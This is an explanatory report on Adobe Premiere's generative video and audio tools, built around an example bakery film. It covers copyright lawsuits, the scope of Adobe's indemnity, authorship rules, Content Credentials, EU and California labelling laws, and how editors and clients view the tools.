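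The August status comes from a map of AI copyright cases on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026) identify SlimLM as the model in the Lyon and Kleiner cases. *Molly Tanzer sues Adobe for copyright infringement in AI* (2026) describes the third suit. The site's page on *Lyon v. Adobe* also mentions a suit by the SEIU Pension Plan related to Adobe's AI training.

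The Dorcus case, brought by seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and voice performers, is the most relevant to Premiere. Loevy & Loevy's *Dorcus v Adobe Complaint* (2026) alleges that Adobe trained its voice models on the plaintiffs' recordings and in doing so extracted their voiceprints, which Illinois law protects as biometric data. The complaint names Enhance Speech and speaker labeling in Premiere among the products at issue. According to Capitol News Illinois, the case was one of nine such suits filed against technology companies that week.

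The plaintiffs argue that a license for a recording does not give the speaker's consent to a voiceprint. If a court agrees, Adobe could have a valid copyright license for every recording and still have broken the law. The Illinois statute provides for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. The plaintiffs also want Adobe to destroy or retrain the models. The complaint does not cover Adobe's customers or the models that generate video, music and sound effects.

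Adobe also comes up in a lawsuit against Nvidia. Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026) describes an amended complaint in which authors allege that Nvidia shared pirated books with Adobe for a project on extracting text from PDFs. This allegation does not concern Firefly either.

### A licensed model can still produce an infringing clip

Suppose a mural covers the wall beside the bakery and appears in the editor's reference frame. Firefly then generates the street from a new angle, with a recognizable copy of the mural. The licenses for Firefly's training data don't protect the editor, because the copy came from the editor's own frame. Under US law, the editor can infringe the artist's copyright without intending to.

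Adobe's (2026) terms for generative AI make users responsible for what they put in and for how they use the output. Users may not upload protected material, including trademarks, without sufficient rights, and may not try to generate something substantially similar to another person's work. Adobe does not warrant that the output is free of infringement, and warns that other users may get the same or similar output.

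When Firefly was new, an Adobe executive told Fast Company Middle East that "risk is never zero, hence why we offer indemnification."

### Who pays if someone sues

Under its terms of April 23, 2026, Adobe indemnifies certain customers against claims that a Firefly output directly infringes copyright, trademark, publicity or privacy rights. This means Adobe will defend them and pay the resulting damages or settlement, up to a limit.

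These terms cover only team and enterprise customers who bought Creative Cloud Pro Plus or Creative Cloud Edition 4 with Firefly indemnification included. Individual Creative Cloud Pro subscribers have no such protection. Some enterprise contracts instead refer to Adobe's *PSLT* (2024), separate terms that also cover patent claims. Customers on Edition 5 or the ordinary Pro plan for teams should check which terms their contract includes.

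The feature also has to qualify. *Eligible Firefly Features* (2025), Adobe's list from September 30, 2025, includes video from text or images, sound effects from text or a voice, and Generative Extend. It doesn't include music, which Adobe had not yet launched in Firefly, so a later version may add it. The list excludes partner models and betas.

| Material in the bakery film | Covered by the indemnity? |
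|---|---|
| Firefly video or sound effect, made and exported on an eligible plan | Probably, if Adobe counts Premiere as an eligible program |
| The same clip on an individual plan | No |
| The same clip made in the Premiere beta | No, because Adobe excludes any program labeled beta |
| A clip from Veo, Kling or another partner model | No |
| Generated music or a soundscape | Neither is on the September 2025 list, so check the current one |

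Premiere's coverage is uncertain because Adobe's (2024) list of eligible programs included Photoshop, InDesign, Lightroom and Adobe Express, but not Premiere. Adobe has since added Premiere's Generative Extend to the eligible features, which suggests that Premiere is now covered.

Coverage also depends on who exports the film. It begins when a user on an eligible plan downloads or exports the output, and placing the output in a project is not enough. In Adobe's 2024 example, one user generates an image and another exports the project, and the second user's export is the one that counts. If a production company generates a shot and a freelancer exports the film on an individual plan, the shot may not be covered.

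Several exceptions are awkward for editors. Adobe will not pay for claims that arise from modifying an output, combining it with other material or using it in a particular context, but editors trim and grade nearly every shot in a film and place it next to others. A claim that the generated shot itself copies someone's film should not "arise from" a color change, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The mural is a clearer case, because Adobe excludes claims that an input such as a reference frame would have been enough to cause by itself.

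The April terms limit even a covered claim to $10,000 per output or set of related claims. US courts can award up to $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A business with more at stake would need a negotiated contract or its own insurance.

Editors can still use beta output commercially unless Adobe marks it otherwise, according to an Adobe statement that a user quotes in *Many features still in Beta* (2024). They do so without the indemnity. This affects music and soundscapes made in Premiere between September 8 and November 10, while both tools were in beta.

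### Partner models and customers' footage

Adobe leaves users to decide whether a partner model suits their project, and its terms require users of these models to be at least 18. Creative Bloq's *Adobe claims its AI tools are 'commercially safe'* questioned how Adobe's promise applied to an application that also offered models from companies without the same commitments on training data.

Adobe requires the developer of a partner model, or the company hosting it, to agree by contract not to train on Adobe customers' content. That protects the bakery's footage, but it doesn't mean that the developer had permission to use the footage it trained on earlier.

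The legal risk from such training is still unsettled. In a July summary in *AI Copyright*, Contreras (2026) lists one US ruling that training a language model was fair use, a US exception that permits some copying without a license, but that building a library of pirated books was not. In a second case, Meta won because the authors suing it had not developed their evidence well enough. A third court rejected fair use, and that ruling is on appeal. A German court ruled in July that the music generator Suno had infringed copyright, The Next Web reported. None of these rulings decides whether a particular clip from Veo or Kling infringes, but they help explain why a cautious client might prefer Firefly.

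Adobe also promises not to train its own models on prompts, reference frames or other media that customers submit in Premiere. In its summary for the EU, it answered "No" when asked whether it had trained the video model on data from users of the model or of its other products. A community manager gave a similar answer about voice recordings in *Firefly Generative Speech Beta be used my data to train or improve* (2025), a forum thread started by anoopvijayan.

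The promise covers training but not how long a service keeps an uploaded frame. Users may not use generated clips to train or improve an AI system.

### Music in a film and music on its own

Using a commercially released song in a film normally requires two licenses. The composer or publisher grants a synchronization license, which allows the filmmaker to combine the composition with moving pictures. The record company usually grants a second license for the recording. A filmmaker who hires a band to record a new version needs only the synchronization license. Broadcasting the film may also require payments to a collecting society.

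An editor who uses a track from Generate Music doesn't have to negotiate either license. Adobe calls the tracks "universally licensed" and claims no ownership of them, so the bakery can use one in an advertisement. But someone who believes the track copies their song could still make a claim.

It is less clear whether the bakery could also release the track on Spotify. Adobe's April terms treat audio like any other output and do not ban releasing it alone. In *Firefly Generate Soundtrack (Free Credits)* (2025), a thread on Adobe's forum, a user asked about a suspected restriction on standalone files and was told that users could use the sound any way they liked. Because a forum reply is not a contract, anyone planning an album should get written confirmation from Adobe.

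Releasing a generated track on its own can also lead to disputes, because two users may get similar tracks, possibly without exclusive rights for either. If one registers a track with an automatic matching system such as YouTube's Content ID, the other could receive a claim on a video. Keeping the project file, with its saved prompt and generation history, would help that user dispute the claim.

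The songs in Premiere's mobile app come with much narrower rights. Stout reports that iPhone users can choose from hundreds of thousands of tracks from Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group, but only for personal, non-commercial videos. A bakery could not use one of these tracks to advertise a cake, even if an employee made the video on a personal phone. Adobe offers its stock music for commercial work.

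### Copyright in a film with one generated shot

In its terms, Adobe treats the output as the user's content but warns that it may not be protectable. Adobe can give up any claim of its own to a clip, but only the law determines whether the user has a copyright in it.

US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in Thaler v. Perlmutter, a case about an image whose owner named an AI system as its sole author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

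Editors usually do more than Thaler claimed to have done, since they write prompts and choose between results. In a January 2025 report, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, however many, do not give users of current systems enough control over the output to make them its authors. In 2023, the Office refused to register a picture for which the artist Jason Allen had entered at least 624 prompts, because he would not exclude the AI-generated parts from his claim.

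A film can have a copyright even if it contains unprotected material. In 2023, the US Copyright Office applied this principle to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting the author's text and her selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the individual pictures she had generated with Midjourney.

In the bakery film, copyright would protect the recorded shots, the script and the edit as usual. It probably would not protect the four-second shot of kneading hands if the editor generated it from text alone. A competitor could then use that shot in another film without infringing copyright, but could not copy the sequence around it.

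The Copyright Office says that people who put their own work into a generator keep their rights in whatever part of it remains recognizable in the output. When the crew's own reference frame of the street becomes the first frame of the clip, its framing and lighting may therefore stay protected, but the buildings the model invents as the camera moves would not be. The editor may also have rights in creative changes made afterward, such as painting new elements into the shot, though trimming it is unlikely to be enough.

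A producer who registers the film for copyright has to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from the claim. A full four-second shot probably counts as more than trivial. This is much easier to do when the film is finished if the crew has kept a note of which shots it generated, with which model and which reference frames.

Ownership matters most when the generated material is valuable by itself. The bakery may not care if someone copies its kneading shot, but it would care more about a generated mascot or tune that it uses in every advertisement, because copyright might not stop a rival from using it. Trademark law may still protect a mascot or tune that customers associate with the business.

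### How Content Credentials record the use of AI

Content Credentials are signed metadata about a file's origin. They follow C2PA, an open standard that Adobe developed with other companies. For a generated shot, they can include the name of the program used, a notice that an AI model made the picture, and a list of the files that went into it.

The signature protects this record from unnoticed changes. The program first computes a hash, a short number that changes if the file's data changes. It puts the hash in a statement, called a claim, together with references to the rest of the record. It then signs the claim with a private key:

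claim = hash(video data) + hashes of the statements about the video

signature = sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash. If someone brightens the baker's face in another program without adding a new record, the new hash won't match and the check fails. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the record is complete or that the scene really happened.

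Premiere attaches the credentials when the editor exports the film. According to Adobe's July FAQ, users set their preferences once on the Adobe Content Authenticity website, and Premiere then applies them at every export. Adobe's list of Firefly features says more firmly that Adobe will add credentials to any exported project containing a Firefly asset. An editor who needs the credentials should check the exported file instead of relying on either description.

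Credentials are easy to lose. A website may strip the metadata when it compresses an upload, another program may not copy it when it converts the file, and a screen recording creates a new file without it. The C2PA standard allows an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the credentials, which can help recover them. Without such a watermark, a film that has lost its metadata looks the same as one that never had any, so missing credentials do not prove that a shot is real.

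Adobe's terms forbid users from removing or altering credentials or watermarks that come with an output. An editor who has to deliver the film in another format can keep the original export, with its credentials, and a list of the generated shots.

### Labelling rules in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide generators and people who use them at work. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to mark generated video, images and sound in a form that computers can detect. EU negotiators agreed in May to give systems already on the market until December 2, a grace period that has now ended. The marking rule exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the material, an exemption that may cover much of what Enhance Audio does.

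Professional users have to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered material that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A generated view of the baker's real street could therefore qualify even if no person appears in it, but a loaf floating through space would not, because nobody would mistake it for a real event.

The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose that the work contains such material, but in a way that does not spoil the viewing. A drama could perhaps do this in its credits. A documentary about the bakery may need a clearer notice, because viewers expect the street it shows to be real. The rules can also apply to an American production company if people in the EU see the result. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million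 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Private, non-professional use is exempt.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free tool for detecting their own output and give users the option of a visible label. They must also embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and its version, and when the material was made. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

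The California law does not require the editor to label the finished bakery film. But from January 1, 2027, large online platforms will have to show users any origin data detected in uploaded files, and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. More of the credentials Premiere adds at export should then reach viewers.

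## How editors use the tools and what they object to

Labelling rules matter when a generated shot reaches an audience, but many generated shots never need to reach one. From the least demanding use to the most, an editor may want a temporary picture for a client meeting, two seconds of footage to cover a cut, or a convincing view of a real shop.

| Use | Example in the bakery film | What has to be right | What can be wrong |
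|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A drone shot the crew will film next week | Length, rough framing and mood | Almost everything else |
| Brief insert in the finished film | Flour falling on a table | The grade, the movement and the client's permission | Which table it is |
| Shot of something real | The baker at the shop door, under the sign | All of the above, plus the face, the lettering and the street | Very little |

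### Placeholders

Reviewers mostly recommend the first use. Beier suggests building a rough sequence, generating temporary shots of about the right length, and showing the cut to the client. The camera, visual effects and sound teams then get the approved timings.

Suppose the bakery film opens with a drone shot over the rooftops. The editor generates a six-second version, and the client finds the opening slow. The editor trims the shot to four seconds and moves the title to the left, where the sky is empty. The drone operator then knows what to film, and the production avoids paying for a flight that the client would have rejected.

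Beier treats the generated shot as a brief rather than as footage fit for delivery. The crew will replace it, so banding and a garbled shop sign hardly matter. After Adobe's demonstration, the Digital Camera World writer also expected the tools to be useful at least for rough edits and first drafts.

The main danger is that nobody replaces the placeholder, because a plausible drone shot is harder to notice in a final check than a black gap. Editors can keep placeholders on a separate track and mute that track before the final export, so that any shot they haven't replaced shows up as a gap.

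Clients can also become attached to a temporary version, a problem film composers know well from temporary music. If that version uses generated video, it may include a shot that a drone operator can't film, such as the camera flying through a closed window.

### Who finds the tools useful

After trying the July beta, ProVideo Coalition's reviewer predicted that social media creators would use the Generative Media Tool "all the time". Editors of network series probably wouldn't use it at all, and their employers might forbid it. The reviewer expected most other editors to fall somewhere in between.

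The reviewer based this partly on experience with Generative Extend. The reviewer calls it useful but tries to avoid it, and had used it on real projects only a couple of times, when there was no better option. Generative Extend was already in the toolbar and performs an easier task than Generate Video, so convenience alone may not be enough to make editors use a generator regularly. This is one editor's experience, and someone who makes five short videos a day could have a very different one.

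Digital Production considered the audio repair tools arguably more useful to working editors than a synthetic drone shot, because they improve existing recordings. gen-ai.news' *Adobe MAX Kicks Off This Week as Company Shares Stats* (2026) reports that in Adobe's November survey of US creators, the three kinds of AI help with video that respondents chose most often were adding effects or removing unwanted elements (21%), arranging clips into a story (19%) and cleaning up sound (18%). Premiere's object removal, Assistant and Enhance Audio fit those answers better than Generate Video does.

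Users on Adobe's forum disagree about whether generation belongs in Premiere. In November 2025, payam_ty asked for access to generative video features and called them essential to professional work. Earlier that year, antonioa89540766 had asked how to remove Generative Extend from the toolbar (*Is there a way to disable Generative Extend in Premiere Pro?*, 2025). An Adobe community manager replied that this wasn't possible. Another user said Premiere has plenty of tools that people don't use and wondered why anyone would want to remove one for that reason.

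In *Allow us to disable Generative Extend* (2025), an editor of legal video gave a good reason for wanting the feature's button removed. If AI video reaches a courtroom or a witness, even by accident, it can affect the whole case and may lead to fines. Such an accident is possible because several people with different levels of experience may work on the same video. The icon that Premiere now puts on generated clips makes a mistake easier to find but doesn't prevent one.

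### What clients and streamers allow

Netflix's 2025 guidance for production partners separates temporary from final material much as Beier does. Telling the production's Netflix contact may be enough if the generated material is temporary and meets several other conditions. For example, the tool must not train on the production's material, and nobody may use it to replace performances or union-covered work without consent. Generated material in the final deliverables requires written approval.

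Netflix can approve shots made with generative AI. In 2025, it said that its Argentine series *El Eternauta* included a building collapse made this way, and that the shot took a tenth of the time conventional effects would have taken. An editor on a Netflix series should ask about the particular shot rather than assume that generative AI is banned or allowed.

Advertising clients have similar rules. In Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), an art director says her team can use AI to storyboard an idea but not to generate people in final ads. Another art director's company allows AI in final work only if the developer trained the model ethically and the result doesn't infringe copyright. Clients also want work sooner. A film director describes having two or three days to prepare a pitch, which makes a quick placeholder attractive. These are individual interviews, so they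 don't show how common such rules are.

In 2024, the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers, published guidelines that urge filmmakers to be open about generated material and warn that audiences may mistake it for a real record.

Digital Production advises studios to document, budget for and test their choice of model, as they would any other technical dependency. The bakery's producer should therefore ask before the edit starts which models the client accepts, whether frames may go to the cloud, and whether generated material may stay in the finished film.

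### Adobe's case

At IBC, a broadcasting trade show in Amsterdam, Adobe's Anton Knoblach told Pennington about a commercial in which every clip is perfect except one. The editor can now generate that shot instead of searching a stock library, abandoning the idea or sending out a crew. Knoblach said that Adobe was "not trying to automate taste or artistic judgment".

The example explains the appeal well, but it's an awkward one for Adobe. The art director's client forbids generated people in finished commercials, and any product shown has to look exactly like the real one, so the crew will probably still have to film missing shots of people or products.

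Adobe also cites its surveys of creators. It introduced the September update by claiming that "nearly nine in ten creators" grow their business or audience faster when they use creative AI tools "like Adobe's". The figure comes from Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026). In November, Adobe used a lower figure, 78%.

| | June report | November report |
|---|---|---|
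| Sponsor | Adobe, with The Harris Poll | Adobe |
| Sample | More than 16,000 creators in eight countries | More than 2,000 creators in the US |
| Whose answers count | Those who use or have tried creative AI | Those who currently use it |
| Said it accelerated the growth of their business or following | 87% | 78% |

The difference doesn't show that creators became less enthusiastic over the summer. The June figure was 96% in India (Adobe's Indian release, 2026) and 91% in Australia (Adobe's Australian release, 2026). If all eight countries counted equally, the other six would average about 85%. The US figure could already have been well below 85% in June.

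A bigger problem is that the June survey covered people who publish several times a month and earn money from it, mostly on social media. Adobe's methodology note contrasts them with people employed full-time in traditional creative jobs, so many professional Premiere editors fall outside the group. The survey also asked about creative AI in general, not Adobe's tools. No Film School's *Adobe Unveils New Generative Media Tool in Premiere, Plus More AI-Powered Updates* (2026) changed the claim by giving the result as nearly 90% of Adobe's "creators".

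Even for social media creators, the answers can't show that AI caused the growth. A creator whose audience doubled doesn't know what would have happened without AI. A survey of current users can also miss people who gave up. Suppose 100 creators try a tool, 60 think it helped, and 25 of the other 40 stop using it. In a survey of the remaining 75, 80% would say it helped, compared with 60% of everyone who tried it.

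Self-reports are better evidence of how people work and feel. In June, 93% of respondents said creative AI helped them produce content faster, while 57% said the output typically needed moderate or extensive editing. Both answers fit what reviewers found in Premiere, where the tools produce a first version quickly but leave the editor a lot to do.

### Jobs, training and authenticity

Knoblach's example also shows why people worry about jobs. If the production would otherwise have abandoned the idea, nobody loses work when the shot is generated. If it would have bought a stock clip, a stock contributor loses a sale, and if it would have reshot the scene, a crew loses a day's work. Adobe gives no figures for how often each happens.

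Sound designers have a similar worry about Generate Soundscape, which is meant to produce a whole layer of their work at once. ProVideo Coalition reported in September that they were skeptical of it, and remarked drily that companies always say such features aren't taking anyone's jobs. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, represents composers and other music creators. In a December 2024 study, it forecast that 24% of music creators' income would be at risk by 2028.

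Adobe's executives reject the idea that AI will replace creative workers. Karen Robinson says, "A universe in which AI replaces folks? I don't see it," in the headline of an interview by Fear, *How Adobe is protecting its creatives from AI theft* (2026). Deepa Subramaniam, another Adobe executive, says AI is "not meant to replace your creativity" in Fear's *Adobe doesn't want to force AI down your throat* (2026). Adobe may well mean this, but a client who needs fewer sound designers can still hire fewer, whatever Adobe intends.

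Adobe's best evidence is a count of US job postings for creative professionals, which rose 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. But the first count used Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the second used data from Revelio Labs, because Indeed had changed its policy. If the new source captured 8% more of the same advertisements, the count would have risen by the same amount with no extra jobs. Adobe acknowledges that its method changed and that postings aren't hires. The increase is too weak as evidence to settle the question either way.

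The film industry's other troubles make it hard to isolate AI's effect on editing work. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in the Los Angeles area, counted about 16% fewer shooting days in 2025 than in 2024, and less filming means less work for editors regardless of AI.

Adobe's survey of working professionals is more useful on how they see their prospects. About 86% of the US group were positive about AI on balance. Yet 46.2% of that group and 51.2% of the UK group were likely to call it a threat to their profession. The survey covered 403 Americans and 203 Britons, so the five-point gap could easily be chance, but the worry is clearly common. An editor can like the tools and still worry, because getting a rough cut sooner may mean fewer days of paid work.

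The concern is greatest for beginners. Assistant editors typically sort clips and label takes, the kind of task the AI Assistant is best suited to. Beginners also learn the footage by doing this work, which later helps them judge a cut. Some of Adobe's respondents reported fewer social media jobs because clients now generate that material themselves, and people often start with small jobs like these.

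Adobe replies that AI also helps people enter the profession. In its study of people training for creative work, 77% considered generative AI very or extremely important to their future careers. This finding reflects their expectations and doesn't show whether anyone will hire them. The share of creative job postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%, though this comparison is subject to the same change of data source.

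Money may also affect who uses AI. Foley (2026), in *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?*, reports a survey in which over half of creatives used AI, with higher adoption among those who could "afford to take the risk".

Union contracts offer limited protection. IATSE, the union that includes the Motion Picture Editors Guild, has a contract with the Hollywood studios that runs until July 2027. Under it, employers can require members to use AI but can't make a member write prompts that displace another covered employee. A studio can still hire fewer assistants for its next show. Screen composers in the US generally work as independent contractors and have no equivalent contract.

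Some objections have little to do with employment. A graphic designer told Adobe that posters made with AI looked good but felt like cheating. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) describes a group of "Deliberate Skeptics". Nearly half of them have at least ten years' experience, and only 4% use AI every day. Their experience may help them see better than most what a generated shot lacks, but they also have less practice at generating good ones.

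Creators also disagree about whether to tell their audience they used AI. In Adobe's June survey, 49% said they always or often disclosed it and 18% said they rarely or never did. 75% believed their audience could already tell, but the survey didn't test this on audiences.

### What other editing programs offer

Editors who don't want a generator in the toolbar can choose another program, although most alternatives now have some AI features. This comparison covers features introduced by early 2026, and some companies may have added more since.

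CapCut, an editor popular for social media video, comes closest to Premiere. Its owner, ByteDance, also develops Seedance. CapCut users can generate clips from text or images and edit them in the same application. Premiere's advantages are its choice of models from several companies, reference frames taken from the cut, and a timeline built for longer professional projects.

DaVinci Resolve mostly applies AI to material the editor already has. Version 20, from 2025, can rearrange a song to fit a new length. It can also generate scenery beyond the edges of a shot from a text prompt, which is closer to what Generative Extend does than to generating a new clip. Resolve's newer connection to outside agents could bring in other generators, but the editor would have to set that up.

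Avid Media Composer, which many film and television editors use, has AI tools that transcribe dialogue, search it and match it to the script. In January 2026, Apple added tools to Final Cut Pro that search footage by spoken words or picture content and mark the beats in music. None of these tools creates new footage, so an editor using either program would typically generate the baker's missing shot elsewhere and import it.
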